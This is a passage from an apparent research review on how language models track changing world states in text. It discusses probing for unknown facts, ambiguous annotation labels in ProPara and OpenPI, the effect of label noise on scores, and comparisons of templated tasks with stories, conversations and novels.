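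Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill an opaque container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The model is told to answer "unknown" if the character is unaware of the contents. In one experiment, the question was about a character who was not in the story, so the correct answer was "unknown". When the researchers copied in activations from a run on a story that did include the character, the model's answer changed to a drink such as "beer".

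They also varied a sentence about whether Bob could see what Carla was doing. If he couldn't, the model answered "unknown" when asked what he thought was in her container. They then replaced the activations at that sentence with those from a story in which he could see her. Doing this between layers 10 and 23 of Llama 3 70B changed the answer to the actual drink. In later layers, the answer changed only if they also replaced the activations at the question. The model seems to store information about who can see whom and use it to retrieve the drink when it reaches the question.

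This is causal evidence, but it comes from just 80 very similar stories that the model had already answered correctly. Also, the person missing information is Bob, while the reader of the story knows what is in both containers. A reader of a TextWorld transcript may have no way of knowing what is in the fridge.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a three-way probe. It trains linear probes to classify statements as true, false or neither, where "neither" means that the model's knowledge doesn't sufficiently support the statement or its negation. It also finds that common linear probes do not reliably identify truth. This could be partly because a probe with only two labels has to assign one of them to an unsupported statement. However, the statements do not describe a changing world, and the relevant knowledge comes from the model's training, not from a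 story in its prompt.

Results in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that it is unsafe to use the simpler method of training a probe on true and false facts and treating low confidence as "unknown". The study probed a model that moved through a small grid described in text, with the whole grid visible at every step. The probes' average uncertainty, measured as entropy, rose from 1.49 before the model reasoned about its next move to 2.09 afterwards. The whole grid was still visible, so the rise must reflect how the model held the information or how well the probes could read it.

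A successful probe for a hidden fact also needs a baseline. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studies games against an opponent whose strategy is hidden from the model. It compares probes on Llama 3.1 70B with a linear predictor that receives only the observable features of the game. The predictor did almost as well as the probe at recovering the opponent's strategy, which depends mainly on how often the opponent has made each move. It could not recover the opponent's type, which can't be computed as a weighted sum of the observations. The probe's success on type is therefore much better evidence that the model has inferred something from what it observed.

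Models can also fail to act on missing information. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models planning problems about stacks of blocks with part of the initial state left out. The models had to choose the one question whose answer would determine the shortest plan. The best models then available were right less than half the time, and they tended not to choose "not sure" even when it was an option. The problems were written in a formal planning language, so a failure to understand English can't explain the result. Newer models may well do better.

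None of these studies uses labels assigned by a rule to test whether a probe can distinguish "false" from "unknown" in an English text about a changing world. A simple test would pair transcripts from the same TextWorld game. The apple is in the fridge in both, but only one player looks inside. The engine's record of the apple is identical, so a probe that has only learned where apples usually are would give the same answer for both. To check that the probe isn't just detecting the words "open fridge", the second player could open a different container and the first could open both.

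Only the player changes anything in TextWorld, so a fact the player has learned would still never become unknown again. In stories, this often happens. If Nina leaves her key on the table and her brother tidies the house while she is out, the reader may no longer know where the key is. A simulator with a second character who acts out of sight could produce such cases, where labels change from "true" back to "unknown".

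## When readers could disagree about the correct label

When a story mentions a closed drawer that nobody opens, careful readers agree that its contents are unknown. Other texts divide them:

> The scissors are in Box 1 with the key. Move them to Box 2.

Suppose a text puts a key and scissors in Box 1, then says that someone moved them to another box. One reader concludes that both objects moved. Another takes "them" to mean only the scissors, since even a single pair takes a plural pronoun, and concludes that the key is still in Box 1. Such a text has annotation ambiguity because competent readers could assign it different state labels, and each may feel sure of the answer.

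| Situation | Example | How careful readers respond |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation ambiguity | "Move them to Box 2", as above | They give different answers and can defend them |
| Missing information | "The key is in one of the boxes." | They agree that its box is unknown |
| Labelling error | The text puts the key in Box 1, and the label is Box 2 | They agree that the label is wrong |
| Difficulty | The key moves twelve times | Some slip, but they agree after checking |

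Valid differences in interpretation and annotation mistakes can look alike in a dataset, because both appear as disagreement between annotators. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for separating them. Its four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to deciding whether a text establishes a fact. They labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label, then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations supported its label. A label counts as legitimate variation if it has a valid explanation, and otherwise as an error. By this test, an annotator who leaves the key in Box 1 has given a legitimate label, while one who puts it in Box 3 has made an error.

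The annotators did the second round two months after the first. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses these repeated judgements to estimate how difficult each item is, separately from lasting differences between annotators.

### Three candidates for the truth

Whether a reason is valid depends on what the label is supposed to record. There are three candidates:

- **What the simulator did.** This is the change that the program made to its record.
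- **What the sentence strictly implies.** A fact is true only if it holds in every state that fits the words.
- **What a typical reader concludes.** Readers also use common knowledge and guesses about what the writer meant.

The three agree for "Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2" but can differ in the scissors example. The program may have moved both objects, and most readers may assume that it did, but the words allow two readings. If *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the sets of states that fit each reading, the strict label depends on their union, *I*₁ ∪ *I*₂. The scissors are in Box 2 in every state in the union, so "the scissors are in Box 2" is labeled true. The key is in Box 2 in only some of those states, so its location is labeled unknown.

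#### Removing a hat that isn't there

In one item that Tang and colleagues added to the boxes task, the command is "Remove the hat from Box 0", but the hat is in Box 3. They describe removing an absent object as an illegal change of state in one place, and elsewhere treat it as a no-op, a command that does nothing, so the hat stays in Box 3.

Both views are reasonable. Strictly, the instruction cannot be carried out in any state that fits the earlier text, so no possible state remains. A reader who assumes the writer had a purpose may instead decide that "Box 0" was a slip for "Box 3" and that the hat is gone. Models that drop the hat give the same answer as this reader, so their failures here are weaker evidence of a flaw than their failures with two pills, where removing the pill from Box 0 clearly leaves the one in Box 3.

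Researchers could avoid the dispute by adding a few words, as in "Nina looked for the hat in Box 0, found no hat there, and left the other boxes alone."

#### The last red one

Alchemy's workers saw the beakers before and after each change, so the record shows what they were trying to describe. Their words can still fit another change. Here is an invented example with three beakers:

> The first beaker has 2 red, the second beaker has 1 green, the third beaker has 3 red. Drain one from the first beaker. Pour the last red one into the green one.

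"The last red one" could mean the last in the row or the last one used.

| Reading | First beaker | Second beaker | Third beaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last in the row | 1 red | 1 green, 3 red | empty |
| Last one used | empty | 1 green, 1 red | 3 red |

A single ambiguous phrase can put all three labels in doubt, because every beaker's contents depend on how it is read. The simulator would record only one of these rows, and a model that chose the other would score zero out of three. A later instruction might show which reading is correct. For example, "Drain two from the third beaker" is possible only if the third beaker still has its liquid.

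The best standard depends on what the researcher wants to test. Strict implication suits tests of whether a model follows only the words, while the typical reader's conclusion is better for testing whether it understands text as people do. The simulator's record provides correct labels only where it matches the chosen standard.

### How people and models treat ambiguous pronouns

*AMBICOREF* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) contains pairs of sentences that differ only in a verb phrase. In "Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian", most people take "she" to be Emily. In "Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian", "she" could be either woman. Crowd workers chose a person and marked the choice as definite or likely, or marked the pronoun as ambiguous.

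For the sentences that the researchers considered clear, workers chose the intended person 83.2%, 91.9%, 85.8% and 68.3% of the time in the four types of sentence. The lowest figure is for sentences like "Daniel baked the boy a cake after he asked for one", where nearly a third of answers differed from the intended reading. For the ambiguous sentences, most workers either marked the pronoun as ambiguous or lacked confidence in their choice.

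The researchers then tested five coreference systems, programs that match pronouns to the things they refer to. For each system, they measured the share of answers that would have to change to turn its results on the clear sentences into its results on the ambiguous ones. The share was 11.7% for a system based on SpanBERT and between 0.6% and 4.0% for the other four, which mostly linked the pronoun to the first person mentioned, whether or not the sentence was ambiguous. All five had learned from data with a single correct answer for each pronoun, so little in their training would have led them to treat ambiguous sentences differently.

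#### One object or several

Readers can also disagree about how many things a plural pronoun refers to. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) describes a text in which Tom and Dick go to a restaurant "with Harry" and the next sentence is "They ate a pizza." Here "they" may exclude Harry, which is less likely if the text begins "Tom, Dick, and Harry went to a restaurant". The opening example uses "with the key" to create the same ambiguity.

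Earlier experiments had found that people are more likely to continue with "they" after a sentence about a waiter and a waitress than after one about a waiter and a customer. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters partly matched people's preferences. Qwen2.5-7B gave "they" a probability of 0.151 after the first kind of sentence and 0.075 after the second.

Dang and colleagues also studied sentences in which two objects become one. In "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it", the word "it" can mean the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form. The researchers asked two of the models several questions about 44 such sentences.

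| Question and answer | Aya-Expanse-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Is "it" ambiguous? Yes | 100% | 100% |
| What could "it" refer to? Names both original objects | almost never | 50% |
| Which of these does "it" refer to? Chooses the combined object | 37.3% | 22% |
| Can "it" refer to the combined object? Yes | 61.4% | 59.1% |

The models always identified the ambiguity when asked about it directly, but when they had to choose from a list, they rarely picked the option that any of the objects could be meant. They correctly described "it" as unambiguous in 97.7% of simple sentences, so they were not just calling every pronoun ambiguous. A model can therefore answer a question about location without mentioning an ambiguity that it would identify if asked.

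Dang and colleagues did not ask human readers these questions, so the study doesn't show how far the models fall short of people. Larger models may behave differently.

An ambiguous pronoun doesn't always make the state ambiguous. If the engine is attached to the boxcar, sending either one normally sends both, so they end up in the same place whether "it" means the engine, the boxcar or both together. But after "The engineer detached the engine from the boxcar and sent it", the referent determines which one leaves. Researchers should work out the state under each reading before they discard a sentence.

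### What happens when people label real procedures

In ProPara and OpenPI, people worked out the states from existing text, so there is no simulator's record to check them against. The labels have to be based on either what the text strictly implies or what readers conclude from it, and annotators can mix the two.

#### ProPara

Five crowd workers labelled locations in ProPara's paragraphs about scientific processes, and their average pairwise agreement was only 0.67. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues estimated the best score a person could get by taking, for each paragraph, the worker whose answers best matched those of the others.

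| Question | Best-matching worker | Best model in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the entity created, destroyed or moved? | 91.67% | 62.95% |
| When does this happen? | 87.66% | 36.39% |
| Where does it happen? | 62.96% | 35.9% |

Even the worker who agreed most often with the others matched them on only about 63% of the "where" questions. A model that scored 63% on these questions might therefore be about as good as a person, but the same score on "when" questions would be poor.

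Ye, Obiso and colleagues (2025), in *ProPara-CRTS*, had three trained graduate students revise the dataset. They corrected 789 problems.

| Problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing implied change | 209 | A caterpillar hatches, but the larva it used to be never ceases to exist |
| One name for different things | 198 | The parent tadpole and the new tadpole |
| Location too general | 81 | Blood is in the "heart", although the text has "left side of your heart" |
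| Inconsistent labels for the same event | 67 | An animal that dies is "destroyed" in one paragraph and unchanged in another |
| Separate outcomes under "if" | 63 | Thick magma explodes and thin magma flows |
| Part of something splits off | 50 | Water moves some of the sediment and leaves the rest |
| One change in two steps | 45 | Two sentences both describe how a plant makes glucose |
| Two changes in one step | 40 | Rain becomes surface water, which then evaporates |
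| Not a process | 36 | A list of what the liver does |

Some of these cases are ambiguous, but merging two tadpoles into one is an error because a reader can see that they are different animals. Death is ambiguous because one annotator may reason that the animal no longer exists and another that its body still does. Readers can agree on what happens to the glucose but disagree on when, because the text describes the same change twice. Both labels for the blood are true, and readers could disagree only about how detailed the label should be.

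Students still disagreed on some labels under the stricter rules. On 100 paragraphs that more than one student labelled, they reached a Cohen's κ of 0.72 for changes of state. Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement and equals (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the actual rate of agreement and *c* is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone gave 70% agreement, a κ of 0.72 would mean about 92% actual agreement. For locations, the students' agreement was an F1 of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match.

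#### OpenPI

Readers are more likely to disagree about the labels for OpenPI's how-to articles, because workers could name any entity and any property. *Understand the Dynamic World* (Li and Huang, 2023) cites the label that a knife becomes dirty when somebody cuts celery into sticks, which some cooks would disagree with.

Some labels came from information outside the text. For each article, Tandon and colleagues showed two of the four workers the pictures as well as the text. These workers reported 15,445 of the final changes, and those who saw only the text reported 14,483. One of the extra changes was a cut potato turning grey. A model given only the text may have no way to infer that change.

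When other workers checked the labels, most of the errors they found involved obscure properties or timing. About 45% were obscure properties or values, such as a clubhouse whose state was "spoken of". Another 20% were changes that belonged to a later step. For example, a worker might report that the vegetables were in the pot when the text had only said to prepare the pot.

In *OpenPI-C*, Wu, Li and Ji (2023) asked two annotators whether each remaining change was certain, uncertain or impossible. They kept a change only if both chose "certain", which removed about 32%. In one article on improving your aim, the step is to keep your hand from shaking, and the label is that the lungs go from full to empty. The worker who wrote the label may have known that people often breathe out as they aim, but that isn't in the text.

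Wu and colleagues describe these 32% as changes that readers cannot reliably infer, but the two annotators disagreed about roughly nine in ten of them. The rule removed every change on which the annotators disagreed, which was 29% of the total. They agreed that the label was uncertain or impossible for only about another 3%.

Most workers in the original study had accepted these labels as valid. The later annotators had to say whether a change was certain, which is closer to strict implication. Much of the difference may therefore come from the question they were asked, and only some from careless labelling.

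### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a probe predicts a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the key is in Box 2, and a share *e* of the test labels is flipped at random. A perfect probe then scores only 1 − *e*, because it disagrees with every flipped label. More generally, a probe with true accuracy *a* has an expected score of

*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

The first term counts correct predictions with correct labels. The second counts wrong predictions that happen to match a wrong label.

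| Share of labels flipped | Perfect probe | Probe with true accuracy of 90% | Probe with true accuracy of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| 20% | 80% | 74% | 62% |

The noise lowers good scores more than mediocre ones, so it also makes probes look more alike. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap between the last two columns shrinks from 20 points to 12. Whole-state scores fall much more. If a state has seven such facts and each label is wrong 10% of the time, a perfect probe matches the complete label in 48% of cases (0.9⁷).

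If researchers know the fraction *e* of test labels that were randomly flipped, they can recover the true accuracy *a* from the measured accuracy *m* using *a* = (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). Random flips in the training labels also do limited harm when there are plenty of examples, because most texts of each kind still have the right label.

#### Why consistent disagreement is worse

Scores can be misleading if the wrong labels follow a pattern. Suppose 10% of texts contain an ambiguous "them", and the annotators always apply it to both objects. A probe can learn this rule from the training labels and score 100%. A model that always uses the other, equally reasonable reading scores 90%. The gap looks like a difference in tracking, but it comes only from how "them" is interpreted.

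A model can get credit for making the same mistake as the annotators. In one ProPara paragraph, plant remains turn into peat, but the original annotators missed that the remains cease to exist. GPT-4o missed it too, so its answer was scored as correct, while a model that understood the process would have lost the point. Ye and colleagues later revised the label, and GPT-4o's answer is wrong under the new one.

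Wrong labels also tend to cluster in the cases that matter most. In Alchemy, only 12.4% of beakers require tracking, because the rest are unchanged or empty. If all the wrong labels were for those beakers, an overall error rate of only 5% would mean that about 40% of their labels were wrong.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Dropping disputed items

Removing every disputed item gives cleaner labels and can help a model trained on them. Wu and colleagues examined the output of two models on 50 procedures. The model trained on the original OpenPI data invented 749 changes, compared with 393 for the model trained on the cleaned data. Part of the drop may come from shorter answers, since the cleaned training data has about 5.7 changes per step, down from 7.4.

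But dropping disputed items also removes much of what makes ordinary text hard. The most common repair in ProPara-CRTS was to add an implied change, so that the labels matched what a knowledgeable reader would understand. The OpenPI-C rule removes such changes whenever one of two readers has doubts, which limits the labels to what the text makes certain. Dropping disputed items therefore suits a test of what a text strictly implies, but not a test of how well a model infers what the text only suggests.

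#### Accepting several labels

A test can instead give credit for every defensible answer. *OPENPI2.0* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this for differences in wording. It groups names such as "coffee maker" and "espresso machine", then adds paraphrases generated by a language model. The added paraphrases raised text-davinci-003's score for naming which properties change over a whole procedure from 0.362 to 0.450. However, a manual check found that only 83.3% of the new entity names and 59.4% of the new property names were correct, so some of the increase may come from giving credit for wrong answers.

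When a state is ambiguous, researchers should accept only answers that match one complete reading. The example of "the last red one" has two readings. Either the third beaker is empty and the first holds one unit, or the third still holds three units and the first is empty. A scorer that checked each beaker separately would also accept an answer in which both were empty, which neither reading allows.

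#### Keeping the distribution of labels

Another option is to record how many readers chose each label. If 60% of readers think the key moved to Box 2 with the scissors, a well-calibrated probe should give that location a probability near 0.6. This preserves information that a majority vote would discard, but it takes many readers. If the true split is 60 to 40, the standard error of the estimated share with five readers is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 22 percentage points. With 100 readers, it is about 5 points.

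The distribution also reflects both real disagreement and careless answers, so it is most useful alongside explanations like those Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected. Confidence ratings also help, because a 60–40 split could come from readers who are all sure of their answers or from readers who are all guessing.

Better instructions can prevent some disagreements between annotators. Zhang and colleagues had two experts rate how important each entity is to a procedure. For "Defeat a Thug", one expert gave "you" the top score of 5, because the procedure can't be done without the person doing it. The other gave it 1, because every procedure has such a person. A clearer definition of importance could have removed this disagreement, which more ratings would only have measured.

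#### Checking a sample by hand

A manual check takes little work and gives an estimate of the error rate. Wu and colleagues labelled 50 items themselves at each of their three stages and agreed with the crowd workers on 90%, 92% and 84% of them. With only 50 items, 84% agreement is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 71% to 92%. A check also doesn't correct errors outside the sample, and researchers who wrote the instructions may overlook the same things as the workers who followed them.

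Simulated worlds make such checks more useful, because researchers can compare people's answers with the simulator's record. If several readers agree with each other but not with the record, the text probably doesn't convey what happened in the simulation. If the readers disagree with each other, researchers can ask for their reasons and decide whether the text allows both answers.

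## Stories, and how far the text still is from web text

Small language models do much better on short stories than on commands about numbered boxes. Scores on the boxes task may understate what these models can do, or the stories may be easier for reasons unrelated to their style. Knowing how closely the stories resemble web text helps in judging between these explanations, though text can resemble web text in several ways.

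### Measuring the distance

Vocabulary is the easiest part to measure. As a text gets longer, it keeps introducing new words, but more and more slowly. Heaps' law describes this growth as *V*(*n*) = *K n*^β, where *V* is the number of different words among the first *n*, and *K* and β are constants that depend on the kind of text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that vocabulary grows much faster in human writing than in text from any of the language models it compared. In template text, the vocabulary soon stops growing because the program runs out of new names.

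Researchers can measure the variety of sentences by replacing every word with its part of speech and looking for recurring sequences. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) describes two measures, the share of texts with at least one common sequence and the number of common sequences per token. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) applied both to TinyStories and SimpleStories, two collections of simple stories written by language models. At least one of the 100 most common part-of-speech sequences of six words appeared in 100% of the stories in TinyStories and 88.9% of those in SimpleStories, with 0.026 and 0.016 such sequences per token. The exact phrase "once upon a time" occurs in 59% of the stories in TinyStories, while the most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories occurs in 7%.

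Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, two Llama models had median perplexities of 1.32 and 1.21 on their own output and 2.60 and 2.11 on the output of other models. Perplexity was highest on human writing. A simulated story that a language model has rewritten is therefore probably still more predictable than one by a person, even if no template is left in it.

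Two other differences have no standard measure, but a simulator makes them easy to calculate: the share of state changes that no sentence states outright, and the share of sentences that describe no change and serve only as distraction.

#### How often the next word depends on the state

It also matters how often predicting the next word requires remembering earlier events. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (*Short-Context Dominance*, 2025) looked for the shortest stretch of preceding text that lets a model predict the next token correctly, with a lead of at least 20 percentage points over its second choice. Even in long documents such as government reports and book chapters, 75% to 80% of the tested tokens needed no more than the last 96 tokens. They tested only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, so the figure leaves out words that depend on something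 the model had lost track of.

In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) identify tokens that depend on distant text. A token qualifies if a reference model gives it a probability above e⁻² (about 14%) with the full text of up to 32,000 tokens, and if that probability is at least e² (about 7.4) times its probability with only a nearby chunk of 4,000 tokens.

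Neither measure isolates dependence on the state. A surname from 5,000 tokens earlier can count as distant even if nothing in the story has changed since, while a whole 70-word story about moving objects fits into the last 96 tokens. With a simulator, researchers could measure dependence on the state directly by changing one early event and counting the later words whose probability shifts. Still, the existing results suggest that remembering much seldom helps a model predict web text. The boxes task is very different, because nearly every question in it depends on the state.

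More complex training text may still help models learn to track entities. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop*, researchers trained models with 28 to 500 million parameters on either human writing or a simplified version of it. The models trained on the original writing did better at entity tracking.

### Stories about tidying a room

Drożdż and Heilbron wrote a program that generates stories about a woman tidying her room. It chooses from six names, twelve objects and four places (a bag, a basket, a box and a drawer). The stories have five levels of complexity. The first level has one object in one place, and in the second, one object moves between two places. The third has two objects and three places, the fourth has three of each, and the fifth has four of each.

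In one story at the fourth level, Anna puts a postcard in a box and notices a scarf in a basket. She moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch in the box. Then she pauses to check her phone. The question is where the postcard is.

The stories are pleasant to read but very uniform. Every example in the paper opens with a woman who "began tidying up her room", a phrase even more common here than "once upon a time" is in TinyStories. Anna's story has six sentences, and all but the first and last concern where an object is. The story gives every location explicitly.

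#### People and models

The researchers recruited 48 native English speakers online. Each person read 36 test stories from the first four levels and 10 other stories, with at most 40 seconds to read and 15 seconds to answer. They typed the object's location for half of the test stories and chose from given answers for the other half. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, leaving 41 people for the open questions and 43 for the multiple-choice questions.

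People answered 75.3% of the open questions and 79.3% of the choice questions correctly. From the first level to the fourth, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% on open questions and from 89.0% to 76.0% on choice questions. Each additional level reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 32%. How recently the object had appeared in the story made no significant difference, so forgetting the beginning of a longer text does not fully explain the drop.

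The base models, which had no instruction tuning, took a version of the choice task. Each story had two possible continuations, one in which the woman later picks up the object from the right place and one in which she picks it up from a wrong place. A model was correct if it gave the right continuation the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Each model had 550 items across all five levels.

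Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and according to Drożdż and Heilbron, tracking reached human level at 410 million. Complexity also affected the models, though larger ones less. It lowered accuracy by 18 points in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and by 7 points in the 13-billion-parameter one. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at every level of complexity.

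A model might do well by guessing where such objects usually go, so the researchers also replaced the objects with invented words, such as "kel" for "key", and with improbable ones, such as a kidney, a volcano or happiness. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of the original, although the models assigned the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower. This rules out guessing from typical locations and shows that a text can become much less predictable without its objects becoming harder to track. But only the nouns changed, so the result provides little evidence about unfamiliar sentence patterns.

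### Did the boxes format hide the ability?

Drożdż and Heilbron blame the program-like format of the boxes task for small models' failures in earlier work. Their own task reads more naturally, but it also differs in several other ways that make it easier.

| | Boxes task | Tidying stories |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What does this box contain? | Where is this object? |
| Correct answer | Every object in the box and no others | One place, or the more probable of two continuations |
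| Changes | Put, remove and move, up to 12 in total | Moves only, a few per story |
| Empty boxes and removed objects | Yes | No |
| Comparison with people | None under controlled conditions | 48 people with a time limit |

A model can locate an object in these stories using only the last sentence that names it, whereas listing a box's contents requires combining all the sentences that affect the box. In all eleven examples with open questions, the answer is the last place named in that sentence. A model could therefore answer them with a lookup like the one Tang and colleagues found in the boxes task, without keeping any record of where the other objects are.

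An even cruder rule is to answer with the last place the story mentions, whichever object it concerns. The table applies this rule to the same eleven examples, one for each object the test asks about at each level.

| Level | Examples | Last place in the story is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The rule works for six of the eleven, but people saw more stories from the easy levels. If all the stories follow the same patterns as the examples, as the program's fixed sequence of events suggests, the rule would be right in 28 of the 36 stories that each person read, or 78%, which is about as accurate as the people were. They probably did not use this rule, since they made mistakes at the first level, where it never fails, but the average human score is still easy to match.

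The study's control for recency doesn't exclude the rule, because it covers when the object appears in the story, not when its location appears. Anna's postcard is the first object in its story, but its location, the box, is also the last place mentioned. Separate scores for each object would help, because at the third level the rule always fails for the first object and always works for the second.

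In the choice task, the corresponding rule is to pick the continuation that starts from the more recently mentioned place, which gets seven of the eleven examples (64%) right. In three of them, the wrong continuation starts from a place the story never mentions. The largest Pythia model scores 89.6%, far above this, so it must be doing something better. The evidence is weaker for the 410-million-parameter model, because a mixture of such cues and some real tracking could bring its score close to the human average. The answer options don't seem to be badly skewed, since the smallest Pythia model scored close to 50%. Researchers could confirm this by scoring an untrained model, as *Augustinian BabyLM* did for the boxes task.

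#### Open answers give a different threshold

The 410-million figure also depends on how the models answer. Pythia models did no better than chance on open questions, and the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models scored 55.3% at 1 billion parameters, 65.6% at 13 billion and 93.5% at 32 billion. People scored 75.3%, higher than the 13-billion model, although the model's average includes the fifth level, which people did not have to do.

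Part of this gap comes from having to produce an answer. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares tasks in which a model must produce an answer with tasks in which it only has to prefer one, and argues that having to produce the answer penalises small models most. The boxes task has this problem too. When Kim and colleagues compared models with and without extra code training, the smaller ones often broke the required format or left out some boxes.

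The boxes format probably hides some of the tracking that models do, as Drożdż and Heilbron claim, but their experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the wording. Researchers could test this by giving Pythia the original boxes texts and asking it to choose between "The guitar is in Box 6" and "The guitar is in Box 2". They could also ask it to list everything in the basket at the end of a tidying story. If Pythia does well on the first test and badly on the second, the type of question affects its performance more than the style of the text does.

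The study also does not show that models can learn tracking without code. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 includes some code.

### Stories that vary the order of places

Varying the order in which places appear in stories can make the last-place rule fail. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used 192 stories varied in this way in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. In one, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta then moves the wine to the fridge. Each story mentions both places twice, and across the set each place comes first or last equally often.

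OLMo 2 13B did well when asked where the object was at the start or the end, which supports Drożdż and Heilbron's claim that such models can track locations in stories. The model could also name the person who moved the object. But it did badly when asked who had put the object in its first location, and tended to name the person who moved it later. Rewording the questions so that they differed only in the location they mentioned did not remove this bias.

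The model also made mistakes about what the second person knew. Marta moved the wine herself, so she must know it is in the fridge. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model gave "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". A correct answer about an object's location is therefore weak evidence that a model has a coherent record of the events that put it there.

### Conversations with one detail changed

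In *PRAGWORLD* (2026), Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made small changes to conversations and tested whether models changed their answers when they should. For example, if one speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, changing the other's reply from "he didn't" to "he did" means the garage now contains oranges. The researchers also replaced one object with another, swapped two objects, changed a number, turned "all" into "some" or "and" into "or", and added odd details such as a birthday cake that changes colour when someone claps.

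The 500 handmade test items come from 77 conversations. Another 2,114 items come from conversations that GPT-4 Turbo wrote and a program altered. Every item is a yes-or-no question. The table shows the percentage of handmade items answered correctly.

| Model | Original conversations | Answer should change | Answer should stay the same | Correct answer is "yes" | Correct answer is "no" | Every version right |
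|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 52.7 | 93.7 | 42.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.6 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 86.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 70.3 | 54.9 | 94.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 65.3 | 56.1 | 68.5 | 93.5 | 28.3 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 55.4 | 45.1 | 10.8 | 96.0 | 14.3 |

The last column counts a group as correct only if the model answers correctly for the original conversation and all its altered versions. Vashistha and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that small changes easily cause the models to make mistakes, but GPT-3.5 did about equally well on original and altered conversations. The percentages are consistent with 98 originals and 402 altered versions, or about five conversations per group. If GPT-3.5 had an independent 71% chance of answering each one correctly, it would get all five right only 18% of the time (0.71⁵). Its actual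 score is more than twice that, so its mistakes tend to fall in the same groups, and certain conversations seem to be hard for it in every version.

A more obvious weakness in the table is that Llama 3.2 1B answered "no" to nearly everything. Fine-tuning on the other 2,114 items raised its score for getting every version right from 14.3% to 32.7%, but part of that gain came from saying "yes" more often. Its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 59.2% on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and fell from 96.0% to 78.9% on the others.

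In a separate test, the researchers cut off 15 conversations at different points and asked 364 questions about the people and things in them. The correct answer to half the questions was "yes". GPT-3.5 got 86.0% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 85.2%. None of the models in the study is close to the current best, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's models can do.

One author wrote the label for each handmade item, a second checked it, and they kept the item only if they agreed. For some changes, though, the label depends on a convention. When "All grapefruits are in the playroom" becomes "Some grapefruits are in the playroom", they take "some" to mean "not all". Most listeners would too, but the new sentence is still strictly true if all the grapefruits are there. A model that reads it strictly cannot answer "unknown" and may be marked wrong. Changes from "he didn't" to "he did" don't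 have this problem.

### The same models on template facts and on novels

*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on both template sentences and complete novels. The models received each text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and answered the same questions after every chunk, with the correct answers changing as the text progressed.

| | Template facts | Novels |
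|---|---|---|
| Text | About 87 sentences like "Mary moves from kitchen to hallway", scattered through unrelated fiction | 39 novels, such as *Around the World in Eighty Days* |
| Average length | 128,000 tokens | 150,600 tokens |
| Average answer changes per question | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Format | Open answer | Choice from 5.5 options on average |
| Average accuracy | 39.4% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy on the questions with the most changes | 33.3% | 53.0% |
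| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 75.5% |

In one question about a novel, the reader has to name Phileas Fogg's current means of transport, which changes from a steamer to a train and then to an elephant.

The models' higher scores on the novels don't show that natural writing makes tracking easier. A random choice among 5.5 options is right 18% of the time, and the standard correction for guessing, (57.5 − 18) / (100 − 18), lowers the score for novels to about 48%. The models may also remember famous books from their training. Novels often repeat a fact, whereas a template sentence usually appears only once, so a model that misses it can't recover. Only 7% of the questions about the template facts ask just where somebody is or who has something. The rest require counting, comparing or combining facts.

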